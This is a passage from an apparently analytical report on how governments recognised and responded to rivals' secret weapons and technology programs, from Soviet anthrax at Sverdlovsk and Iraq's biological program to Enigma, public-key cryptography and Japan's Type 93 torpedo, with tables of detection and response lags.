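Meselson could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team visited in June 1992 and August 1993 and published its findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, the team started with a government list of 68 people whose families were due compensation. It checked the list against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead.

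They then mapped where each victim had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometers long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

The date of the release came from the military reservists among the patients. Five of them lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes beside Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport show that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, and almost never in that direction for the rest of the month. Contaminated meat could not explain cases that lay along the path of one day's wind. The release alone could also explain the long run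 of deaths, because experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease. The last fatal case in Sverdlovsk began about 40 days after the release.

A Russian official had objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to it. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a plume spreads. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometers downwind, the dose at the center of the plume falls about 40-fold, but the plume also widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls only fourfold.

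They also estimated how much anthrax had escaped. About 2 percent of the workers in a pipe shop 2.8 kilometers downwind had died. The team took a US military estimate that about 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them. Monkey experiments suggested that deaths would change by 0.7 standard deviations on a bell curve for each tenfold change in dose. A death rate of 2 percent lies 2.05 standard deviations below the midpoint, so the dose d was

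log₁₀(d) = log₁₀(8,000) − 2.05/0.7, which gives d ≈ 9 spores

Under their plume model, a worker there would have inhaled just over two of every billion spores released, which means that about four billion spores escaped, weighing a few milligrams. Different monkey data and assumptions gave an estimate 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

American weapons specialists rejected these amounts. The DIA had estimated in 1986 that up to 10 kilograms escaped, over 10,000 times more. Kilograms of spores almost certainly could not have come from vaccine research, which the treaty allowed, but a gram could have come from either a research laboratory or a weapons factory. People from the Soviet program later said that maintenance workers at an anthrax production plant had failed to replace a filter. Meselson and colleagues established that the anthrax came from the compound, 14 years after the DIA had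 reached the same conclusion, but they wrote that the work done there remained unknown.

### The defectors and the scale of the program

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, according to most accounts, including the University of Maryland slides. Zilinskas dates the defection to March. British officials questioned him for several months, and he described a network of institutes using genetic engineering to make diseases harder to treat, a program that extended far beyond one military compound in the Urals. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow on 15 May 1990, so they had recognized the scale of the program by then.

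Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 and publicly that spring. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak, said that the KGB had first blamed it on natural causes and later admitted that military work was responsible. He also said that his own experts had still tried to hide the program from him when he was president. In September 1992 Russia signed a statement acknowledging that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

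Kanatjan Alibekov (now Ken Alibek), Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected that autumn. He gave many details of production, but both governments already knew of the program and Russia had admitted it. Even then, the Americans learned the full extent of the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, only when a team visited in 1995. Wampler and Blanton cite an estimated capacity of 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

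The lag in noticing the Soviet program depends on which judgment counts as recognition. The first written suspicion came about six to seven years after the 1973 decree, and the DIA's judgment about Sverdlovsk came a few months later. Recognition of the program's scale took about 16 to 17 years. Each figure would be two to four years longer if the program started with the political decision of 1969–71. The University of Maryland slides describe 18 years of successful Soviet cheating, but American analysts suspected it for more than half that time.

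### Iraq

Iraq restarted its biological weapons work in about 1985 and was making anthrax and botulinum toxin in quantity by about 1989. The United States suspected this before the Gulf War began in January 1991, within about six years of the restart, and vaccinated about 150,000 of its troops against anthrax. But coalition planners did not know about Al Hakam, Iraq's main production plant, and their aircraft never bombed it.

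After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's unconventional weapons. Its second biological team visited ten sites in September and October 1991. According to CBW Events' *October 2016 selections* (2016), the sites included a pharmaceutical plant, a blood bank and vaccine factories, and the team found no biological weapons. Iraqi officials told inspectors that Al Hakam made animal feed.

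Iraq's purchases exposed its program, as Pakistan's had exposed its centrifuges. Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for much of it. By early 1995 UNSCOM, which had received documents from other governments, had concluded that Iraq had used at least some of these imports for weapons. Iraqi leaders knew they were under pressure. The Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995) records them on 5 February discussing how the commission's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, might interpret the biological file.

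Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons program on 1 July 1995 but denied having put any agent into weapons. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan on 8 August, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* (Aita 1995) reported on the admission four weeks before he left, although popular accounts often credit him with exposing the program.

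His defection did lead to further disclosures. On 20 August Iraqi officials took inspectors to a farm that they said belonged to his family. The IAEA records that the farm held more than a hundred trunks and boxes, with documents on every category of weapon. By October Ekeus had reported that Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and deployed them before the war, according to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*.

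### Project Coast

In 1980, South Africa's military had only one person working on chemical and biological weapons. It launched a much larger secret program, Project Coast, in April or May 1981. *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981–1995* (Gould, 2005) describes the program's aims as developing irritants and incapacitating agents, poisons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for soldiers. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran it through front companies, and its biological laboratory started work in 1983. In 1984, the US Centers for Disease Control sent South Africa samples of the Ebola, Marburg and Rift Valley fever viruses. Laboratories exchanged such samples for ordinary research, so the request would not have looked suspicious.

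*The Rollback of South Africa's Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Burgess and Purkitt, 2001) dates American awareness of the project to September 1991, ten years and four or five months after it began. It does not cite an assessment or explain how the Americans found out, so this date is less well supported than the others in this section. South African investigators looking into Basson's finances told the CIA and MI6 about the project in August 1993, seven months after President de Klerk had ordered it shut down.

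De Klerk learned of Project Coast only in March 1990, when the military described it to him as defensive. In January 1997 police arrested Basson for selling Ecstasy tablets and found that he had secret project documents. Gould and Folb's *Project Coast* (2002) draws much of its account from his later trial. Some specialists call the program the most sophisticated after the Soviet one, while others call it "pedestrian".

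South Africa kept its biological weapons program, Project Coast, hidden for at least twice as long as its nuclear program, which American analysts had recognized within about five years of its start. Project Coast was smaller and had no test site for satellites to find.

### The lags and the role of informants

The table gives the lags, calculated from the dates above. Recognition means recognition by the US government, except in the fifth row.

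| Program and judgment | Program start | Recognition | Start-to-recognition lag | Capability-to-recognition lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, first written suspicion | 1973 | October 1979 | 5 years 9 months to 6 years 9 months | Positive; anthrax weapons predated 1973 |
| Soviet Union, illegal work at Sverdlovsk | 1973 | March 1980 | 6 years 2 months to 7 years 2 months | Positive; anthrax weapons predated 1973 |
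| Soviet Union, scale of the program | 1973 | October 1989 to May 1990 | 15 years 9 months to 17 years 4 months | Near zero for genetically engineered agents, ready by 1990 |
| Iraq | About 1985 | By January 1991 | At most about 6 years | At most about +2 years |
| Iraq, recognition by UN inspectors | About 1985 | Early 1995 | About 10 years | About +6 years |
| South Africa, Project Coast | April–May 1981 | September 1991 | 10 years 4 or 5 months | At least +1 year 5 months |

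The capability figure for Project Coast is a minimum because its lethal agents existed by March 1990, when de Klerk ordered them destroyed.

Informants, rather than sensors, are often said to end such lags. The Sverdlovsk case partly supports this. American satellites photographed the roadblocks in spring 1979, but analysts understood their significance only after émigrés told them what to look for. Pasechnik's defection is stronger support, because no photograph could have shown what his colleagues were doing to bacteria.

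But informants had told the West about the Soviet program long before Pasechnik did. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, described Moscow's signing of the treaty as cynical deception in his 1985 memoirs. An unsigned State Department memorandum of September 1992, in Wampler and Blanton's collection, summarizes accounts gathered over years from former Soviet citizens who had taken part in the program and who described genetic engineering, new institutes and Biopreparat itself. The memorandum doesn't date each account, so it is uncertain how much reached analysts before 1989. In 1986 the DIA said publicly that the Soviets were using new biotechnology to improve their weapons. Outsiders could dismiss this as Cold War propaganda, and the "yellow rain" affair gave them a reason to. Pasechnik was harder to dismiss because he had run one of the institutes and could answer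 technical questions for months.

Inspectors in Iraq had already established the program's existence from imports and documents when Kamel, the best-known informant, defected. They had legal powers that no inspector had in the Soviet Union, including the right to enter factories and demand invoices. Kamel's defection prompted Iraq to disclose the filled warheads, which nobody had inferred from the purchases.

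## Secret science, codebreaking and weapons first met in battle

Even a well-hidden biological weapons program needs laboratories and trained staff. Some secrets are much smaller, such as a mathematical method, a way of reading a rival's messages, or a torpedo that fits inside a ship, and aerial photographs do little to reveal them. Rival governments learned of such secrets through spies, gaps in scientific journals, or battle, and some apparently never learned of them.

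### The atomic bomb as seen from Moscow

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had enormous plants deep inside the United States, where no Soviet aircraft could photograph them. Moscow learned of the effort from documents, the first of which came from Britain. In the summer of 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Winston Churchill approved the work on 30 August. In late September the Soviet intelligence station in London told Moscow that the British thought a bomb might be ready within two years. Historians usually name the source as John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary, though some name the diplomat Donald Maclean.

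The report arrived within a month of Churchill's decision, but under the coding rules a spy's report counts only as collection. German troops were closing in on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trick. Soviet scientists also disagreed about the bomb. That February, Maslov (1941) had urged a military program in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, against strong criticism from leading physicists in Moscow.

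Beria told Stalin of the British work in a memorandum that historians date to March or October 1942. Soviet recognition therefore came 6 to 13 months after the British decision, and about three years before the first atomic test, on 16 July 1945. By mid-1943 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, was also reviewing reports on American research.

The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Pervukhin, Mikhail* says that Stalin started a small weapons program in late 1942 and early 1943, prodded by his own scientists and intelligence on the Anglo-American work. Soviet leaders were still not fully convinced in September 1944, when Kurchatov was pleading with Beria for more support.

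On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed so little interest that some Western officials thought he had not understood. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet intelligence a description of the bomb and told it that a test was coming. Soviet recognition came around three years before the test, though dating it from Truman's remark would put it eight days after.

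### What the missing papers showed

The physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, worked out the secret without a spy. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in the American journal *Physical Review* that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. The result was important, but a bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, describes the paper as "publicly invisible" after it appeared. In early 1942 Flerov looked for responses to it in recent foreign journals, by most accounts in a university library in Voronezh. He found none, and noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that they were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

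His inference depended on knowing how many papers to expect. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, the year after its discovery. If the journals someone reads would contain m papers on a subject on average, and the papers appear independently, the chance of finding none is e^(−m). For m = 10, that is about 1 in 22,000, so luck would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

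War work was a better rival explanation, since many physicists had left their laboratories to develop radar. But American journals still printed other nuclear physics, and the United States had been at peace until December 1941. The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier the silence was if a secret program existed:

odds of a program after noticing the silence = odds before × P(silence | program) / P(silence | no program)

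Suppose, as an illustration, that a reader began with odds of one to four that a program existed and thought the silence nine times as likely with a program as without one. The odds would become nine to four, a probability of about 69 percent.

The weak point in this inference is that scientists can stop publishing when there is no weapons program. American physicists began voluntarily withholding fission papers in 1940 to keep them from Germany, but President Roosevelt did not approve a major effort until October 1941. A reader who noticed the gap in late 1940 would have inferred an American bomb program about a year before there was one. Flerov was right because he looked later, when the program existed.

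The same method can show that a program is absent. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist on the British project, checked whether German physicists were still publishing and giving their usual lectures. Most were, and he correctly judged that Germany had no crash program.

Flerov's letter does not count as Soviet recognition, because he was one scientist, not a government analyst. He could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got or which kind of bomb they were building. According to Scientific Russia, the government recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

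### Enigma

Germany's armed forces enciphered their radio messages on a machine called Enigma. Polish mathematicians first broke the military version in December 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park then read German messages on a large scale, with interruptions, until the end of the war.

The sender of a radio message can't tell from the message whether someone else has intercepted and read it. The only visible sign of Allied codebreaking was what the Allies did with the information, such as steering convoys around waiting submarines. British commanders hid the source by arranging another explanation for their actions. Before attacking a supply ship they had found through a decrypted message, they would often send an aircraft to fly over it in plain view.

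Some German naval officers came to suspect that the Allies had broken their cipher. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, asked for investigations more than once, and in August 1943 German military intelligence passed on a warning from Switzerland that the Allies were reading submarine orders. Each time, the navy's communications experts decided that the cipher was safe. They blamed radar, direction-finding and spies, all of which the Allies were using.

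The experts trusted Enigma because it had too many possible settings to try, about 1.6 × 10²⁰ in the army version. But nearly all of them came from a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, and the British found a way to test the rotors, which had only about a million arrangements, without trying every plugboard setting. They also used the fact that Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself. If they guessed that a message contained a certain phrase, they could rule out any position where a letter of the phrase lined up with the same letter in the message. For a 20-letter phrase, a wrong position has about a (25/26)²⁰, or 46 percent, chance of having no such match, so this check rules out more than half of the wrong positions.

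Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having recognized the break, so the case is censored, with a lag of at least 12 years and 5 months. The Soviet Union learned much sooner, because Cairncross worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and gave decrypted messages to his Soviet handlers. The public learned last, in the 1970s. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, described the Polish work in a 1973 book, and Frederick Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* made the story famous in 1974.

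### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

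In Cocks's method the recipient picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product n. The sender turns a message m into

c = mⁿ mod n

which is the remainder when mⁿ is divided by n. With p = 3 and q = 5, n is 15, and the message 2 becomes 8. Someone who knows the two primes can easily turn the 8 back into a 2. An outsider would have to split n into its factors, which is trivial for 15 and impractical for a number hundreds of digits long.

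A secret like this fits on a page, as many AI algorithms do, and leaves no trace until someone uses it. GCHQ shared the discovery with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, but computers at the time were too slow for it to be of much use.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working openly in the United States, published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a method close to Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged its work in December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's paper.

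Nobody outside the agencies knows whether a rival government learned of the discovery before 1976, so the recognition date is unknown. Geoffrey Prime, a Russian-language specialist at GCHQ, spied for the Soviet Union until 1977, but no public evidence shows that he knew about it or passed it on. GCHQ lost its exclusive knowledge after about seven years because other people had the same idea, and many secrets of this kind may end the same way.

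### The Type 93 torpedo

Japan developed its Type 93 torpedo, which Americans later called the Long Lance, after a mistaken report about British torpedoes. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, Japan had abandoned experiments with oxygen-fueled torpedoes in 1918 because the equipment kept exploding. In 1926 a Japanese lieutenant visiting Britain overheard that the Royal Navy's newest torpedoes ran on oxygen. They actually ran on oxygen-enriched air, but his report restarted the Japanese work, and engineers built a successful all-oxygen torpedo in 1933.

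Other torpedoes burned their fuel in compressed air, which is only about 23 percent oxygen by weight, so the same weight of pure oxygen supplies over four times as much oxygen to burn fuel. Using pure oxygen also removes the nitrogen that leaves a trail of bubbles. The Tides of History (2019) gives the Type 93 a range of 43,700 yards at 36 to 38 knots, while the standard American destroyer torpedo reached 15,000 yards at 26 knots.

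The weapon's most observable feature was its diameter, 24 inches instead of the usual 21. In March 1937 the American naval attaché and his assistants visited Japan's main torpedo school and asked directly about larger torpedoes. Their hosts replied that one would be too cumbersome for a destroyer and hurried them to a 21-inch model. The hosts also denied experimenting with torpedoes that left no wake. In *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a thesis on American assessments of Japan, Pyke (2016) found that the visitors accepted all this because it matched what they already believed.

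In 1940 the attaché in Tokyo, Henri Smith-Hutton, met a student at a tennis club whose school was about to visit a Japanese destroyer. The Tides of History recounts that Smith-Hutton taught him how to estimate a torpedo's diameter by eye. The student reported a diameter of up to 25 inches and said a proud sailor had told him the torpedoes used only oxygen. Smith-Hutton sent this to Washington on 22 April. The Office of Naval Intelligence vouched for the source (Cox, 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*), but the navy's Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report. Its experts did not believe Japan could have built a better torpedo than theirs, and they considered compressed oxygen too dangerous to use. The safety concern was reasonable, since the American and British navies had both given up on oxygen for that reason.

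The Allies were slow to correct the mistake even after meeting the torpedo in battle. Type 93s first sank Allied ships in the Java Sea in February 1942, but crews who thought they were out of torpedo range sometimes blamed a submarine. In October 1942 an American handbook still listed one class of Japanese heavy cruiser with eight 21-inch torpedo tubes, when each ship had sixteen 24-inch ones. American captains off Guadalcanal held a steady course while firing their guns, which made them easy targets. Mahnken (2011) notes in *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea* that they lost all but one of the campaign's major engagements despite having radar. By Cox's count, Type 93s sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers, and killed over 3,100 American sailors.

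On 20 April 1943, almost exactly three years after Smith-Hutton's report, naval intelligence concluded from prisoner interrogations that Japanese cruisers and destroyers carried 24-inch torpedoes. The navy also recovered intact torpedoes in 1943, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Solomons Campaign* (2009) says the findings from one were slow to reach the crews. The popular site War History Online's *With the Type 93 Torpedo, the Allies Didn’t Know What Hit Them* dates the discovery of oxygen propulsion as late as February 1944.

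### The Zero fighter

The Japanese navy set out its requirements for the Mitsubishi Zero in October 1937. The fighter first flew in April 1939 and was in combat over China by September 1940, where people on the ground could see it. American analysts still understood it poorly. The Zero was a Japanese design with one engine, but Pyke cites a November 1940 report, from a supposedly reliable source, that described it as having two engines and being copied from a Dutch design.

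In January 1941 the Japanese let the American assistant naval attaché sit in the cockpit of a fighter at an exhibition in Tokyo. He noted its weight, its engine power and the alloy in its wings. Some readers of his report accused him of understating the fighter's weight and overstating its speed. American engineers would not have built such a light fighter, but Japan's engines were weak, so its designers had saved weight by leaving out armor for the pilot and self-sealing fuel tanks.

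Better evidence came after Chinese forces shot down a Zero at Chengdu on 20 May 1941 and measured the wreckage. Warbird Forum's *Sussing out the 'Chengdu Zero'* reproduces their data sheet, which gives a top speed of 314 miles per hour and a climb to 13,120 feet in 4.3 minutes. An American attaché sent the sheet to the Navy Department. Claire Chennault, who was training American volunteer pilots to fight for China, gave a copy to the War Department, which ignored it.

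The British had almost the same numbers. A despatch by Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander in the Far East, published in The Gazette, includes an appendix comparing official intelligence figures for the Zero with those for the Brewster Buffalo, the fighter defending Malaya. According to FEPOW Family's transcription, *Performance of the Buffalo Single Seater*, the Zero reached 13,000 feet in 4.3 minutes and the Buffalo in 6.1. The comparison is undated, so British officers may have made it only after the fighting began. Air Vice-Marshal Paul Maltby, who commanded the air force in Malaya, later wrote that the quality of the Japanese air force had come as a complete surprise, according to Papers Past's *R.A.F. Weaknesses in Malaya*.

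After the attack on Pearl Harbor, American pilots worked out the Zero's strengths and weaknesses in a few weeks, mainly by fighting it. Time's wartime article *What Adds Up to a Zero* says the plane's performance puzzled them until they found that it lacked armor and protected fuel tanks. In July 1942 the navy recovered a nearly intact Zero from a bog in the Aleutian Islands, then repaired it and flew it at San Diego. The test pilots' findings broadly matched earlier combat reports.

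### The lags and the discounted reports

The lags in the table are calculated from the dates above. Recognition means recognition by the government in the second column, and the Zero's recognition date is when American pilots and officers came to understand the plane in combat.

| Secret | Observer | Program start | Capability date | Recognition | Start-to-recognition lag | Capability-to-recognition lag |
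|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Soviet Union | August 1941 | July 1945 | March to October 1942 | 6 to 13 months | −2 years 9 months to −3 years 4 months |
| Breaking of Enigma | Germany | By 1932 | December 1932 | Not before May 1945 | More than 12 years | At least +12 years 5 months |
| Public-key cryptography | Soviet Union | By January 1970 | 1973 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Type 93 torpedo | United States | 1926–28 | 1933 | April 1943 | 14 to 17 years | +9 to 10 years |
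| Zero fighter | United States | October 1937 | April 1939 | December 1941 to early 1942 | A little over 4 years | A little under 3 years |

Historians disagree about why American officials misjudged Japanese weapons. Older accounts blame racism, which was widespread. Horodyski quotes an American aviation magazine of January 1941 that called the Japanese the world's finest imitators and dismissed their air force. Pyke thinks Japanese secrecy mattered more. In the 1920s, when Japan answered attachés' letters and let them tour its factories, American reports on its aircraft were accurate, even though their authors already thought little of Japanese pilots. After 1937 Japan shut the attachés out, and analysts fell back on old assumptions.

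Secrecy explains why good reports were scarce, but not why officials rejected the ones they received. Smith-Hutton's torpedo report and the Chengdu data sheet were both right and reached Washington before the war. The navy's own torpedo specialists judged Smith-Hutton's report, and they knew how hard the problem was because they had failed to solve it.

Analysts also accepted false reports. In 1941 several sources rated as reliable said that Japan was building large cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns. Japan had not built or even designed such ships. According to Pyke, the United States ordered six large cruisers to counter them, and when Japanese naval intelligence heard of the order, Japan planned its own in response.

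## From recognition to policy response

The United States ordered six large cruisers to counter Japanese ships that did not exist. With real weapons programs, governments more often made the opposite mistake, working out what a rival was building and then waiting years to act or never acting. The response to India's 1998 nuclear tests took only two days, but no American president ever imposed a sanction over Israel's reactor at Dimona after analysts recognized it.

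### Decision and effect

A government can respond with a statement, an order, money, a new institution, a sanction or a strike. A statement counts only if it commits the government to something, because a rival can ignore a protest and continue its program. Each response has a decision date, when a leader, cabinet or legislature chose to act, and an effect date, when something changed in practice, such as ships taking up station or aid payments stopping. A response can take effect without achieving its aim, as when a sanction stops payments but not a reactor.

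The British attack on the German rocket center at Peenemünde shows how long a decision can take to have an effect. On 29 June 1943, a cabinet committee accepted that the rocket was real and decided to bomb the site. Bombers needed enough darkness to reach the Baltic and return, and June nights were too short. Nearly 600 bombers attacked on the night of 17 August. The decision came within 11 days of recognition, and the raid came seven to nine weeks after recognition. Estimates of how long the raid delayed the V-2 run from a few weeks to several months.

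### Responses within days

US analysts identified the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 15 October 1962. The US response is usually dated to 22 October, when President Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of the island on television, but the Council on Foreign Relations dates his order to 20 October. The quarantine took effect at 10 a.m. on 24 October, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy therefore ordered the quarantine five days after analysts identified the missiles, and it took effect four days later.

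The navy could move this fast because it had started preparing early. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, a report by the chief of naval operations, describes the preparations day by day. Soviet cargo ships called at Cuban ports about 14 times a month from January to July and 46 times in September. On 2 October the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, sent the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, a list of six situations that might require military action, including evidence of Soviet-bloc offensive weapons in Cuba. The next day, 12 days before anyone identified a missile, the commander of the Atlantic Fleet told his subordinates to prepare a blockade force. The navy used a landing exercise to hide some later movements.

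These plans treated a blockade as one part of an air attack and invasion. All the Joint Chiefs favored attacking and invading once they saw the photographs, but Kennedy chose the blockade alone. It needed essentially the same ships, and according to the navy's report, the advance planning "expedited greatly" the operation. Even with the plans, Kennedy and his advisers argued for several days about what to do.

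The quarantine also came too late to keep the missiles out, since analysts judged that the first launchers could fire from about 18 October. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that the ships the navy stopped carried no offensive weapons. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October, after Kennedy had promised not to attack Cuba and his brother had privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey.

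Sanctions after nuclear tests came just as quickly. A 1994 US law required the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to any state that exploded a nuclear device, except the five recognized nuclear powers. India tested on 11 May 1998, and President Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions two days later. Congress let him waive many of them that autumn, and President George W. Bush lifted the rest in September 2001, though India had kept its weapons.

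The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea on 14 October 2006, five days after its nuclear test. Two days later, the US government announced that airborne debris had confirmed a nuclear explosion, so the response lag is negative if recognition is dated from that confirmation. The Council did not need to wait for it, because North Korea had announced the test in advance and claimed success afterwards. North Korea tested again in 2009.

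American and Soviet pressure over South Africa's Kalahari test site also worked within weeks, in August 1977, but it stopped only the visible activity. South Africa continued its weapons work in secret and went on to build six bombs.

### Responses within months

President Truman responded to the first Soviet atomic test in stages. On 19 October 1949, a month after the US government concluded that the test had happened, he approved an expansion of the plants that made material for atomic bombs. A committee had been studying the proposal since July, before the test, so it was nearly ready for his signature.

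The decision whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion ignites a much larger fusion reaction, was harder. Nobody yet knew how to make one work. In late October 1949 a panel of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer recommended against developing it, partly on moral grounds. Truman ordered the work to proceed on 31 January 1950, 133 days after the expert panel on the Soviet test had reported. The United States exploded its first full-scale device on 1 November 1952, more than three years after recognizing the Soviet test.

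The Soviet bomb prompted Truman to ask for a review of US strategy on the day of the hydrogen-bomb decision. His officials delivered it in April 1950 as NSC-68, a paper that called for a large military build-up. Truman put off approving it while he considered the cost. He approved it in September, after North Korea had invaded the South in June, and the military budget then more than tripled.

Response times after Sputnik's launch on 4 October 1957 varied in a similar way. On 8 November the defense secretary told the army to prepare to launch a satellite, and it did so on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Its engineers already had a suitable rocket. New institutions took longer. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, on 29 July 1958, and the agency opened on 1 October. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided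 about $1 billion over four years, mostly for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and languages.

Israel bombed Syria's reactor at Al Kibar on 6 September 2007, two and a half to five and a half months after the United States identified it. The United States did not strike. President George W. Bush later wrote that he had told Israel's prime minister he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies would say it had a weapons program, and they had only low confidence that it did. Both governments had the same photographs, so their responses differed because of how much proof each wanted and how threatened each felt.

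### Responses that came late or did not last

American officials recognized Dimona in early December 1960, and Eisenhower met his top advisers about it on 19 December. According to Cohen and Burr, the officials were angrier in private than they ever were with the Israelis. They asked Israel questions and urged it to admit foreign scientists and accept IAEA inspection. The administration, which had only weeks left in office, considered withholding economic aid but apparently did not do so.

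Kennedy worried more about Israel's program and insisted on periodic inspections, according to Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*. American scientists first visited in May 1961. Israel controlled what they saw, and they never found the underground plant that extracted plutonium. In the late 1960s, when Israel reached the threshold of a weapon, the two governments secretly agreed to accommodate Israel's nuclear status, according to Burr and Cohen.

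The United States responded to Pakistan's enrichment program within months of recognizing it, but the response did not last. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred US economic and military aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without accepting inspections. The United States recognized the Kahuta centrifuge plant between November 1978 and January 1979. Papers released by the National Security Archive show that on 22 January a committee of senior officials decided not to invoke the law, because Pakistan was too important. By March General Zia, Pakistan's ruler, had virtually confirmed the program to a visiting American official, and the State Department's legal adviser found a clear violation. On 6 April 1979, 11 weeks to five months after recognition, the government announced that it had suspended aid.

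US officials did not expect this to be enough. An interagency paper that March rated the prospects of any approach as poor. One proposal was a $290 million aid package, which critics called a buy-off and a senior official wanted to drop. In September a US arms control official told an advisory committee that most of his colleagues were "scratching [their] heads". In November the French, British, Dutch and West German governments showed little interest in taking a harder line.

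Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of 1979. By 8 January 1980, about two weeks later, the White House had finalized an aid package for Pakistan and was looking for a way around the Symington Amendment, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Zia dismissed the $400 million on offer as "peanuts". Congress did not allow a waiver until Reagan was president. The waiver covered aid from 29 December 1981, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack, so the suspension had lasted less than three years.

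The agencies kept supplying evidence during the waiver. In July 1982 a US envoy told Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's nuclear purchases, but officials worried that publicity would endanger the aid, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes how officials argued in those years over whether to enforce "red lines". Washington ended the aid again in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

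The CIA recognized North Korea's plutonium reactor in April 1984, and the United States responded early. North Korea wanted to buy Soviet power reactors, so the United States pressed Moscow to make joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition of the sale. North Korea joined on 12 December 1985, 20 months after recognition. Officials relaxed, although the country still had to agree to inspections. It had 18 months to do so, and got 18 more when the IAEA found that the agency had sent it the wrong documents. The second deadline passed in December 1988 without an agreement. By the time the United States and North Korea signed a deal to freeze the reactor, on 21 October 1994, the spent fuel held enough plutonium for four or five bombs, by Froscher's account.

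Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in October 2003, but Iran ended the suspension in stages from August 2005. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on 23 December 2006. The policy response therefore took 14 months if the suspension counts, or more than four years if only sanctions do.

In March 1980, the DIA concluded that the Soviet biological weapons work at Sverdlovsk was illegal, and the United States questioned Moscow about Sverdlovsk the same month. Soviet officials denied it, and the program continued. Vladimir Pasechnik defected in late October 1989, but President George H. W. Bush did not raise the matter when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta on 2 and 3 December. According to Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, he did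 not raise it because the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening position were more pressing. Hoffman dates the American and British ambassadors' protest to 14 May 1990, while other accounts give 15 May.

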